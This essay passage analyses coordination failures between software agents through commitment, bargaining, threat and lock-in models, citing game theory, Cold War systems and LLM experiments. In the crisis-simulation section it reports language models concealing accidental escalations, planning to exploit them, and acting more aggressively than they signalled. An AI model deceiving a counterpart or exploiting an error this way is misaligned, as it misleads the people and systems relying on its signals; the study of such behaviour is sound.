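The expected payoff is 3(1 − *c*), which simplifies to 6/(5 − *V*). It comes to 1.976, compared with 1.963 without the commitment stage, so the agents gain almost nothing on average. However, the commitment stage replaces some delay with a risk of permanent failure. In 45 per cent of cases exactly one agent commits and the merge succeeds on the first night, but in 12 per cent both commit and the records never merge.

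The commitment stage becomes less worthwhile as players become more patient. It raises the average payoff only while *V* is below 2, and *V* approaches 2 as players lose less from delay. The gain therefore shrinks to zero, but *c* approaches 1/3, so the chance of a permanent collision never drops below 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Offering the choice again before every retry doesn't help either, because the expected payoff is still about 1.98 and the chance of permanent failure rises to 17 per cent.

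These averages count a permanent failure as just another payoff of 0. A company that must eventually merge its records would care a great deal whether a failure was permanent or only a delay, and would do better without the commitment device. If the agents could withdraw commitments that had collided, the permanent failures would become delays again.

### Schelling's crossed letters

Economists have studied the same problem in bargaining, where negotiators commit to get a larger share as well as to be predictable. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. A seller who sees the bet and would sooner sell at $16,000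 than not sell has to accept.

Schelling then imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever makes the first firm offer wins, because the other side can only take it or leave it. But suppose the two must bargain by letter, and an offer binds its writer once signed, before the other side can read it. If the buyer signs for $16,000 while the seller signs for $19,000, there is no sale, although both would have preferred a deal. Each must therefore estimate the chance that the other has already signed, as the format agents must.

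In this setting, being unable to receive messages can give a negotiator an advantage. The other side's commitment cannot deter a negotiator who won't hear of it, so if either side is to hold back, it must be the other one. This works only if the other side knows that the negotiator is unreachable. If each side thinks it is the unreachable one, both sign commitments that cannot both be honoured.

Schelling also expected stalemates outside this imaginary culture. A union leader may stir up members to demand a wage of $2, so that accepting management's $1.60 would cost him his position. Even the person using such a tactic finds it hard to judge how strongly it binds, and management may have a similar tactic of its own. A single commitment can also lead to stalemate if it demands more than the other side can concede. Schelling noted that parties who fear a stalemate may agree to negotiate in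 secret, since a negotiator cannot stake a public reputation on terms the public never hears about.

He also pointed out that contracts like the buyer's bet have a weakness, because the seller can offer the third party a small payment to release the buyer. The same weakness could help the format agents if whoever holds the two deposits is willing to give one back.

### Commitments that may fail

Negotiators rarely know in advance whether they will be able to back down. In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford built this uncertainty into the first formal model of Schelling's argument. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) sets out a simplified version. Two negotiators divide a sum of money, and each announces a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to more than the total, each negotiator privately learns the cost of backing down. With probability *q* it is more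 than the whole sum, so the negotiator is stuck, and otherwise it is zero. Each then sticks to the demand or concedes, and if both stick, both get nothing.

An even split is unstable when *q* is low. Suppose *q* is 0.2 and one negotiator, expecting the other to demand 50 per cent, demands 60. A negotiator who is free to concede will do so, because the other may be unable to. If both concede, each takes what the other offered and they share the rest.

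| Who is stuck | Probability | Change for the negotiator demanding 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64% | +5 points |
| Only that negotiator | 16% | +10 points |
| Only the other | 16% | None |
| Both | 4% | −50 points |

The higher demand gains 2.8 points on average, so it is worth the risk. The other negotiator can reason the same way. In the equilibrium Dutta constructs, both demand 60, they fail to agree 4 per cent of the time, and each averages 48 instead of 50. More generally, if each negotiator is stuck independently with probability *q*, both are stuck with probability *q*².

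Dutta proves that every equilibrium of this model carries some risk of disagreement when *q* is below 1/2. When commitments are more likely to hold, the loss from a collision can be enough to keep the two parties' demands compatible. But an equilibrium with disagreement exists at every value of *q*, so even when *q* is 0.9, the parties could fail to agree 81 per cent of the time.

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's (2008) bargaining model, each attempt to commit has a small cost and succeeds with probability *q*, whatever the size of the demand. They repeatedly eliminated strategies that do worse than some alternative whatever the other side does. In the only outcome that survived, both negotiators try to claim everything and end in conflict with probability *q*².

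A negotiator facing a demand for everything has nothing to lose by making the same demand. If the other side's commitment holds, the negotiator gets nothing either by conceding or by colliding. If it fails, a negotiator whose own commitment holds wins the whole sum. The table below gives average percentage shares when *q* is 0.8, assuming that two uncommitted negotiators split evenly and ignoring the small cost of trying to commit.

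| | Try to claim everything | Don't try |
|---|---|---|
| **Try to claim everything** | 18, 18 | 90, 10 |
| **Don't try** | 10, 90 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides try to commit and get 18 instead of 50. Access to an unreliable commitment device has turned a bargain with many workable outcomes into a problem that shared expectations cannot solve.

Modest commitments do not survive because they are not worth even a small cost. If the other side commits to half, an uncommitted negotiator gets the remaining half anyway. If the other side stays uncommitted, claiming everything pays better than claiming half. The result changes when commitment attempts never fail, because a rival's demand for everything is then certain to hold and paying to oppose it is pointless. Ellingsen and Miettinen find three possible outcomes in that case: one negotiator takes everything, the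 other does, or conflict is highly likely.

Trying to commit does less harm in the format game than in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, where the harm comes from commitments that leave the other side with nothing. In the format game, a follower still gets 2. If attempts to commit succeed less than 47 per cent of the time, each agent does better by trying, whatever it expects the other to do. At a success rate of 40 per cent, they collide in 16 per cent of cases and average 1.63, well above the 1.2 they average without commitment.

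### How far the bargaining models reach

These predictions depend heavily on how commitments fail. In an earlier draft of his paper, Dutta (2011) objected that Ellingsen and Miettinen's model produces disagreement "all too readily". In their model, negotiators are sometimes forced to back down, whatever the other side is doing. A negotiator who is free to back down with little loss will instead hold firm if the other side is about to concede.

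Dutta's own model lets the cost of backing down take any value across a range, and both sides learn both costs almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. Asking for more then has an extra drawback, because the other side would lose more by conceding and is therefore more likely to hold out. If both negotiators face the same cost, disagreement disappears because each would want to make the smaller demand. It also disappears with separate costs if high costs are likely enough.

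His example is a dispute over an anti-corruption bill in India. The activist Anna Hazare and the government had made incompatible public demands, and nobody knew which way opinion would turn. Rallies and polls then showed that Hazare would lose far more credibility by retreating than the government would, and the government backed down. Both sides had committed, but they could see how strong each commitment was before making a final choice. Two deposits of 3 rule out such a retreat, because each is certain to hold.

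A fixed chance that a commitment will fail is still realistic in some cases. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, describe a country that goes into climate talks with a position based on its emissions per person. If new figures undermine that justification before the talks begin, its negotiators have an excuse to change position. In their model, an equilibrium with wasteful delay always exists when three or more parties must agree unanimously. Allowing a deal to pass with one party opposed removes that equilibrium, because the parties then compete to be included.

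### When commitments met in the middle

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) tested commitments that could neither fail nor be withdrawn. They paired students in a laboratory in Jena to divide 12 euros. The proposer suggested a division and the responder set the lowest share they would accept. If they did not agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so disagreement cost the pair 10 euros.

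Each of the 288 participants took part in one of three treatments. In one, nobody could commit. In another, the responder could first announce a binding minimum share. In the third, both players chose a binding minimum at the same time, and the bargain failed if the two minimums could not both be met. Each session lasted 16 rounds, with a new partner in every round.

Self-interested players should have behaved aggressively. A responder who can commit should demand 10 euros, since the proposer would get only 2 if bargaining failed. A proposer should not commit, because it is safer to wait, see the responder's minimum and take the rest.

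Responders committed to demanding about 6.4 euros on average, and none committed to demanding 10. When both roles could commit, proposers also made commitments, and by the last rounds almost every commitment in either role was for 5 or 6 euros. Agreement became close to universal in both commitment treatments. Compared with the treatment where nobody could commit, agreement in the final round was 21 percentage points more likely when only responders could commit and 26 points more likely when both could.

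The result counts against a general claim that simultaneous commitments lead to conflict. A focal point seems the best explanation for why the commitments were compatible. An even split of 12 euros is obvious to both players, as it was to the people who each claimed half of Schelling's $100, and two claims of 6 add up to exactly 12. Demands above 6 were less common when both players could commit than when only the responder could, which makes sense if players moderated their claims to avoid a collision. Players also had to learn to coordinate, as ambitious claims became rarer and agreement more frequent over the rounds. This happened even though partners changed every round, so the even split came to work as a convention for the whole group.

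Chlaß and Miettinen favour explanations based on reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities. They have good reason to, since responders stayed near the even split even when they alone could commit and there was no risk of collision. A preference for fairness probably helped make 6 the obvious number, but it does not explain the whole pattern, because proposers in the treatment without commitment regularly asked for well over half. Chlaß and Miettinen also cite a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders committed in much the same way whether or not they knew of the proposer's commitment, so fear of a stalemate may not always be why people moderate their claims.

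The format agents are worse off than these students because they meet only once, so they have no rounds in which to learn, and because they cannot split a file format between them. Each possible match favours one agent, so the only even-handed solution is a procedure, such as a coin toss or taking turns, which they would have to agree on first.

### Agents that reason alike

Similar habits of thought helped the students, who needed to choose the same number, but they hinder agents that need to choose different things. This matters for software agents because two companies may well build theirs on the same language model.

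*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on the dining philosophers problem, a standard computer science puzzle that goes back to Edsger Dijkstra in 1965. Five agents sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. On each turn an agent can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it holds or wait. If all five first grab the left fork, each holds one and nobody can eat.

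An episode counted as a deadlock as soon as the agents held every fork and none of them had two, or if they ran out of time. Each model played 20 or 30 episodes in each mode. All five agents in an episode ran on the same model and could not communicate.

| Model | Deadlock when all act at once | Deadlock when they take turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
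| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choice | 13% | 0% |

When the agents acted at once, all five models did worse than random choice, although GPT-5.2 deadlocked more often than chance by a margin too small to be reliable. An agent that picks at random has some chance of acting differently from its neighbours. In the first version of the study, Hasan and BusiReddyGari attributed the failures to "convergent reasoning", in which the agents independently reach the same plan and block one another by carrying it out. In the later version, they put more weight on the rules of the game, which give every agent the same view and make it act before anything can set it apart from the rest.

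Taking turns solved the problem for three of the models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 still failed, mainly because their agents waited too much. Claude's agents waited in about 36 per cent of their actions, compared with 11 per cent for Gemini's. Agents can therefore also fail to coordinate when they are all equally cautious, much as two format agents that both wait are left without a leader.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari also varied the rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had failed most often. One round of messages before each action barely helped, and 87 per cent of episodes still ended in deadlock. The agents all sent their messages at once and then acted, so they could not respond to a clash, like Schelling's negotiators whose letters crossed in the post. Three rounds of messages eliminated deadlock in all 20 episodes. So did instructing even-numbered agents to reach right first and odd-numbered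 agents to reach left first. Merely telling the agents to think about what the others would do cut deadlocks to 5 per cent of episodes.

None of these agents used a commitment device, and picking up a fork is a weaker act than posting a deposit. The samples are also small, and newer models have replaced all five. The study is evidence that similar agents tend to make the same move at the same time, which is one ingredient of a collision. *Theory of Scene* (2026), a study of teams of identical agents, also reports that agents acting only on what they could all see chose the same target or workstation. Predicting the others was of limited use, because an agent that was unsure which target to choose was just as unsure which one its copy would choose.

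*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that knowing the other player was a copy helped models when they had to match, as in a stag hunt, but hurt them when they had to choose different actions. It also hurt some models in the battle of the sexes. The advantage in matching games is not dependable. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), agents coordinated less well after learning that their partner was an identical instance, and they tended to defend their chosen convention as the only natural one.

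The distinction matters for the format agents because a commitment helps only if one agent leads and the other follows. Two copies of one model could solve the original problem by both writing A, and they can still do so if both wait. But copies that always make the same choice between committing and waiting never divide the roles, so they collide whenever they commit. If they both write A whenever they wait, they average 2.5 by always waiting, but only about 1.32 if they both commit on the same 47 per cent of occasions.

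## Threats that turn a misunderstanding into a fight

A collision costs the two companies a night's merge. It can cost them much more if their agents then start punishing each other.

Suppose the first agent proposes format A, but the message never arrives. The second agent writes B, and the merge fails. The first agent made a clear proposal and got the wrong file, so it concludes that the second is holding out for B. It announces that if the files mismatch again, it will reject the other company's files for a month. The second agent never saw the proposal, so it sees only a partner that failed to match and is now making threats. It announces the same penalty. The next evening both agents decide to give way. The first writes B, the second writes A, and the files mismatch again. Each agent must now carry out its threat or show that it was empty, which would give the other little reason to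 believe the next one.

Suppose that when one company rejects the other's files for a month, the rejecting company loses 1 and the other loses 4. If both agents carry out their threats, each company loses 5.

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| **Format A** | 3, 2 | −5, −5 |
| **Format B** | −5, −5 | 2, 3 |

The two matches are worth the same as before, but a mismatch, which used to give each company 0, now leads to a punishment that neither agent wanted to inflict.

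The heavier loss barely changes how often the agents fail to match. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent now insists on its preferred format with probability 8/15 instead of 3/5, so the mismatch rate falls from 52 per cent to 50.2 per cent. The average payoff falls from 1.2 to −1.27. A harsher penalty would not help much either, because two agents that independently insist with the same probability, whatever it is, mismatch at least half the time. The threats give both agents a stronger reason to match, which they already wanted to do, but no information about which format to use.

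### What the other side needs to know

A threat works better if it names a format. Suppose only the first agent threatens, saying "Write B and I will reject your files for a month." By writing A, the second agent gets 2 instead of −4 if the first writes A, and 0 instead of −1 if the first writes B. The second agent should therefore write A whatever it expects the first to do, although a plain announcement would have achieved the same result without putting anyone at risk.

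Now suppose both agents make specific threats at the same time. The first will punish the second for writing B, and the second will punish the first for writing A.

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| **Format A** | −1, 1 | −5, −5 |
| **Format B** | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

The first agent now does better by writing B, whatever the second does, and the second does better by writing A. Both threats work, so neither agent punishes the other, but the merge fails every night because one agent writes B and the other writes A.

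A threat has no useful effect on an agent that does not know what the other side is asking for. If the second agent hears only that it will suffer for choosing the wrong format, and thinks either format is equally likely to be wrong, it expects to lose 2 on average whichever it writes, so it has no more reason to write A than before. For the threat to work, the agent must also believe that complying will spare it the punishment. If it expects rejection anyway, it might as well write the format it prefers. A similar problem can arise between agents that punish unfair demands but have different standards of fairness.

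In *Deterrence and Perception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis pointed to two other gaps. Deterrence depends on how much harm the target thinks the other side can do and how likely it thinks that harm is, so it can fail if the two sides have different beliefs about either. The target may also not regard the threatened outcome as harmful. Jervis's example is Br'er Rabbit, the folk-tale character who begs not to be thrown into the brier patch, where he is at home.

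### The deterrence model and the spiral model

*Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (Jervis, 1976) describes two ways in which states misread each other. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and another tries to satisfy it with concessions. The expanding state takes the concessions as weakness and demands more, so the other should have made a firm threat. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe, but each takes the other's precautions for hostility and responds with threats, which confirm the other's fears.

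According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the deterrence model and the spiral model both describe a state that adopts a policy leading to war because it wrongly expects the policy to bring compliance. The mistaken policy is conciliation in the deterrence model and punishment in the spiral model, so the remedy for one makes the other worse. An agent that has just received the wrong file faces this problem when it chooses between asking a question and making a threat.

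Each model has a world war as its standard case. According to an adambrown.info summary of Jervis's later essay on war and misperception, states in the First World War model exaggerate one another's hostility even though they could have resolved their differences. In the Second World War model, aggressors underestimate how willing the defenders of the status quo are to fight.

Historians dispute the first case. Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that Germany's leaders had deliberately sought war in 1914, and if he was right, the crisis looks more like a failure of deterrence. The spiral model is also vague. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera argues that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of, and that this held back research. He distinguishes three types with different causes and solutions. In one, a state protects itself in ways it knows will threaten others. Clearing up a misunderstanding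 might not end that kind of spiral, because the danger each side sees is partly real.

Critics of the deterrence model object that it assumes aggressors are secure and calculating. In case studies, some leaders started confrontations because they felt vulnerable, and persuaded themselves that the other side would give way. Some knew that they could not back down themselves and expected their opponents to make allowances for this. A threat may do little to stop such a leader.

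Both models also rest on a skewed sample. Jervis noted that scholars prefer to study wars, so they know little about how accurately states perceive each other in peacetime. Finding a misperception before every war would prove little if misperceptions were just as common in crises that ended peacefully.

### Audience costs

Threats can trap leaders even without a formal commitment device. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down loses support at home, and this loss, called an audience cost, grows the longer the public confrontation lasts.

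For example, suppose a leader would lose 6 more by fighting than by conceding quietly on the first day, and that the audience cost of backing down rises by 1 a week. After six weeks, the leader would lose more by conceding than by fighting. If both leaders are in this position and neither has conceded by the seventh week, neither has a reason to retreat, even if the dispute began with a misread message.

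In Fearon's model, audience costs let each leader learn whether the other would rather fight than settle, because a leader who cares little about the issue has reason to back down before retreat becomes politically damaging. Learning this is useful when the two sides really want incompatible things, but it does not help a leader who has misunderstood what the opponent wants.

Later tests gave the theory mixed support. Trager's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* describes 2007 work by the political scientist Michael Tomz, who found that audience costs were larger when a country backed down after fighting had begun. He found no evidence that presidents could raise them beforehand with displays of force. Trager takes this as a sign that models in which leaders gradually tie their own hands, such as Fearon's, do not describe real crises very well.

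Studies of crises since 1945 have found few in which audience costs clearly mattered. One reason is that leaders consider unambiguous threats imprudent and avoid them. Another is that voters seem to care more about the policy itself than about whether a leader's actions match earlier words. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* treats as open questions how far voters punish leaders for backing down and how researchers could measure this. Audience costs could still be large, since leaders who fear them will avoid situations that would trigger them. But the lack of clear cases suggests that politicians usually leave themselves a way out, unlike a software agent whose penalties run automatically.

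### Automatic punishment and honest mistakes

When the same two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, punishment removes the gain each would otherwise get from defecting. Suppose both intend to cooperate, but a fault makes each defect by accident in 1 per cent of rounds, and neither can tell an accident from a deliberate defection.

The harshest rule is to cooperate until the other agent defects and then defect for ever. If each agent has a 1 per cent chance of error in each round, there is a 1.99 per cent chance per round (1 − 0.99²) that an error triggers permanent defection. This happens after about 50 rounds on average, and within 100 rounds for 87 per cent of pairs. From then on each agent gets about 1 per round instead of 3, even though neither chose to defect first.

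Tit-for-tat, which Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments made famous around 1980, copies the other agent's last move. It handles errors better, but still not well. If the first agent defects by accident, the second retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates in the round after that, and so on. Another error may end the feud or turn it into mutual defection. In the long run, all four combinations of moves are equally common, so each agent averages (3 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4, or 2. Making errors rarer delays the first feud but does not change this average.

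More forgiving rules do much better against errors. The table compares them using the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma. The last column shows whether a patient partner could gain by defecting on purpose.

| Rule | Long-run average with 1% errors | Does deliberate defection pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Punish for ever after one defection | 1.02 | No |
| Copy the last move | 2.00 | No |
| Copy it, but forgive a third of defections at random | 2.94 | No |
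| Punish only after two defections in a row | 2.98 | Yes |

Forgiving a third of defections weakens deterrence only slightly. A partner that defects gains 1 immediately but has a two-thirds chance of losing 3 in the next round, an expected loss of 2. The partner would benefit from defecting only if the rule forgave more than two-thirds of the time.

The most lenient rule scores best against errors, but a partner can exploit it by defecting every other round. The partner then alternates between 4 and 3, averages 3.5, and never triggers a punishment. The best rule in this comparison therefore depends on whether the partner makes mistakes or is looking for an advantage.

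### Perimeter and the Patriot battery

Military systems use triggers too, and a misreading can set them off. The Soviet Union brought a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, into service in 1985 so that it could retaliate even if a nuclear strike killed its leaders. By most accounts it is normally off, and officials would switch it on only in a crisis. Its sensors would then check for the light, shock waves and radiation of nuclear explosions. If they detected these and the lines to the General Staff were dead, the system would bypass the usual chain of command. Accounts differ on what happens next. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, drawing on reporting by the journalist Nicholas Thompson, says authority would pass to one man in a bunker with a launch button.

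A system like Perimeter could register an accident at a nuclear site combined with a communications failure as an attack, although no false activation is publicly known. But Perimeter may also have reduced the danger of leaders misreading a warning. Valery Yarynich, who helped develop it, argued that leaders who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, because they knew retaliation would follow even if they died. Without it, they might have felt they had to launch at once.

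Perimeter guaranteed retaliation, but the Soviet Union did not advertise it. Like the machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, it could do little to deter an enemy that did not know about it. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when Thompson told the former CIA director James Woolsey about the system, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

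A misreading killed both airmen aboard a British Tornado on 22 March 2003, when a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot it down as it returned from Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how it happened. The Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles partly by their flight path and partly by whether they answered an electronic identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, were very broad because they covered many types from around the world. When the Tornado began an ordinary descent towards its base, its flight path met these criteria. It did not answer the identification signal, most likely because a power supply had failed.

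The crew operating the system fired the missile after it classified the aircraft. They had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They followed their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

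In effect, the battery was enforcing a demand that approaching aircraft identify themselves. Procedures existed for aircraft whose identification equipment had failed, but the Tornado's crew did not know that theirs had, so a harsher or more credible penalty could not have made them comply. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the inquiry, recommended checking each aircraft's identification signal after take-off and making sure that a cockpit warning appears whenever the equipment fails.

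### Crisis simulations with language models

Researchers have begun to put language models in charge of imaginary states in a crisis. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues started this line of work with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted their design to study legal and moral harm. These simulations were built to study conflict, so they bear on misunderstanding only indirectly. The most relevant one deliberately includes accidents.

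In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and an action, which could differ from the signal. Neither saw the other's choices until the turn was over. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory.

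The simulator had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing each action at the level of nuclear signalling or above with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only the model whose action had changed was told that this was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited models to consider telling the other side, but none ever did. Some planned to exploit the accident instead. Gemini, for example, reasoned that an accident had made it look more reckless than it was and that this could help it keep the territory it had gained.

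Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances. That criticism may be too harsh. At the middle and upper levels of escalation, Claude went further than it had signalled in 60 to 70 per cent of its actions, far more often than accidents alone could explain, so an opponent that assumed Claude had done so on purpose would usually have been right.

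Admitting an accident might not have helped much either. A model that had escalated deliberately would also benefit if its opponent believed it was an accident, so the claim is not self-signalling. An independent record of each accident would have been more convincing, but the simulation did not provide one.

Payne also counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The other side de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 per cent, and held its position or escalated after the rest. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude only 34, but their success rates were similar, at 27 and 29 per cent. These figures don't show whether the threats helped, because Payne does not report how often models de-escalated without being threatened. Opponents de-escalated even less often after tactical nuclear strikes, for which Payne gives two figures, 14 and 18 per cent.

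Accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's orders into all-out nuclear war. The model had ordered only a final nuclear warning in one case and a campaign of limited strikes in the other. Gemini chose all-out war once.

These results are hard to apply to coordination failures because one side's territorial gain was always the other's loss, so the models had a real conflict. Several scenarios also described backing down as disastrous, which may help explain why no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Each model played itself only once, the sample is small, and newer models have since replaced all three. The study shows that models can mistake an accident for an attack and leave the mistake uncorrected, but not how they would behave if they wanted the same thing.

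### When the other side really is defecting

Threats do have a use in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where some opponents want to take advantage and only the prospect of punishment stops them. An agent that always cooperates lets its partner take 4 every round while the agent gets nothing. A credible threat to retaliate makes cooperation the better choice for both.

Payne's simulation offers some support. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and then acted with restraint. Its opponents learnt to expect this and escalated, and it lost all four of these games against other models. In games with a deadline, it was much more willing to use nuclear weapons, and it won six of eight. The comparison makes aggression look more effective than it was, because the rules rewarded it with territory and the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too. Even so, opponents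 clearly exploited GPT-5.2 when they did not expect it to retaliate.

The same can happen in the format game. Suppose the second agent understands the proposal to use A but keeps writing B because it hopes the first will give in, which would earn it 3 instead of 2. Explaining the proposal again will not change its mind, but a credible penalty of 4 might.

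## Early commitment and lock-in to a bad convention

Agents can match and still do badly if they have all settled on the worse of two conventions. Suppose the first format agent commits to A, the second follows, and the merge works. Other companies join the exchange, and each writes its files in A because its partners do. Two years later everyone agrees that B would have been better, but a company that switched alone would produce files nobody else could read.

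The original commitment gave the agents a shared expectation, as intended, but that expectation was then hard for them to drop.

### How a few early adopters decide the outcome

An option has increasing returns when it becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. It may improve with use, or its users may gain from being compatible with one another. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, gives the example of railway gauges. A gauge is worth more to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it. Increasing returns can make the winner hard to predict. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, Alfred Marshall speculated as early as 1890 that a market with increasing returns would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start".

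The standard model comes from Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In a simple numerical version, companies join the data exchange one at a time, in random order, and each permanently chooses format A or B. Half are type R, whose systems suit A, and half are type S, whose systems suit B. With no other users, a company gets 10 from the format that suits it and 8 from the other. Each earlier adopter of a format adds 1 to its value for both types.

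At first each company chooses the format that suits it. An R company chooses B only if B's extra users outweigh the two-point difference, so B must be at least three users ahead. Likewise, an S company chooses A only if A is at least three users ahead. Until one format has a lead of three, each format's number of users depends only on which companies happen to arrive. After that, every newcomer chooses the leading format, so its lead keeps growing.

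| Arrival | Type | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Total users (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 10 | 8 | A | 1, 0 |
| 2 | S | 9 | 10 | B | 1, 1 |
| 3 | R | 11 | 9 | A | 2, 1 |
| 4 | R | 12 | 9 | A | 3, 1 |
| 5 | R | 13 | 9 | A | 4, 1 |
| 6 | S | 12 | 11 | A | 5, 1 |

The sixth company's systems suit B, but it chooses A, and so will every company after it. If the third, fourth and fifth arrivals had been S companies, B would have won instead. Each format is equally likely to win, and it takes nine arrivals on average for one to build a lead of three. In 44 per cent of runs, one format has that lead by the fifth arrival, and every later company adopts it.

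The worse format can win. If each earlier user of B adds 1.5 to B's value instead of 1, the same six companies still make the same choices, and A still wins. By the time the 101st company arrives, A has 99 users and is worth 107 or 109 to the newcomer, depending on its type. If the first hundred had all chosen B, B would have been worth 158 or 160. Yet each company chose the format that was worth more to it when it chose.

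*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the work, lists four features of such markets. They can end up with an inefficient outcome even if every choice is rational. An observer cannot predict which format will win from the companies' preferences alone. Early accidents do not average out, although they would if extra users added no value and each type of company kept to its own format. Finally, the outcome becomes inflexible. In the first version of the example, a subsidy of just over 1 would persuade the sixth company to choose B, but once A has 99 users and B has one, the next S company would need a subsidy of more than 96.

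Arthur notes that foresight can make lock-in worse. A company that expects A to win will choose it before the lead reaches three, which makes A more likely to win.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that companies choose only once and that each new user adds as much value as the last. If only the first two users of a format added value, an S company could never get more than 10 from A or less than 10 from B, so both formats would survive.

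### When everyone would switch and nobody moves first

Companies can usually reverse an early commitment. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied whether an industry could still stay trapped in an inferior standard when its members were free to leave. In *Standardization, Compatibility and Innovation* (1985), they concluded that it depends on what the companies know about one another.

Suppose two companies use convention A and get 6 each. If both switched to convention B, each would get 10. A company that switches alone gets 0, while the one still using A gets 5. Each can see whether the other has switched and can still follow.

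If both companies know these payoffs, they don't get locked in. Once the first has moved, the second gets 10 by following and 5 by staying, so it follows. The first can work this out beforehand, so it moves. With more companies, the same reasoning applies, starting from the last company and working back to the first.

Now suppose either company might be reluctant, valuing B at only 4, without the other knowing. A reluctant company would stay on A even if the other moved, and get 5. If a keen company thinks there is a probability *p* that the other is also keen, moving first yields 10*p* and keeping A yields at least 6, so it should move first only if *p* is more than 0.6. Two keen companies that each think *p* is 0.5 will both wait, and both will stay on a standard they would like to leave. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia.

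An announcement can solve this problem. A reluctant company has no reason to pretend to be keen, because it would get 5 instead of 6 if the other believed it and moved. A keen company's message is therefore self-signalling, and neither company needs to bind itself. But Farrell and Saloner also found that talk can increase inertia when companies disagree about the new standard. A company that dislikes the change might follow if the other went ahead, but if it can announce its opposition first, the other may never start.

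Larger groups find it harder to leave a bad convention. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) describes how early choices constrain later buyers and create "collective switching costs", which a user cannot escape by paying only their own share.

### Whether to commit now or wait

These collective costs affect when agents should commit. Suppose two agents must settle on a convention, and A and B are equally likely to prove better. Matching on the better one gives each agent 10, matching on the worse one gives each 6, and a mismatch gives each 0. If they commit to A today and can never change, each gets 8 on average. They do better to wait one period, which reduces each agent's payoff by 1 but lets them learn which convention is better, so each gets 9.

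Now suppose the agents can change conventions later, but each loses *k* by switching. Half the time they will have chosen correctly and get 10. The other half they will switch and get 10 − *k*. The average is 10 − *k*/2, which is better than waiting when *k* is less than 2. On this reasoning, agents should commit early whenever they would lose little by switching.

But neither agent can switch alone. If they have settled on A and B proves better, an agent that switches by itself pays *k* and gets nothing, when it could have had 6. Let *s* be the probability that they manage to switch together, and suppose that otherwise they both stay on A. Committing now is then worth

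½ × 10 + ½ × [*s*(10 − *k*) + (1 − *s*) × 6] = 8 + *s*(4 − *k*)/2.

| Switching cost *k* | Certain to switch together | 75% chance | 50% chance | No chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9.5 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.13 | 8.75 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.75 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 8.38 | 8.25 | 8 |

Waiting is worth 9 points in every case. If switching deducts 1 point, committing early looks better by half a point, but only if the agents are sure they can switch together. If their chance of switching together is one half, they should wait. Even if switching deducts nothing, committing early is better than waiting only if that chance is above one half.

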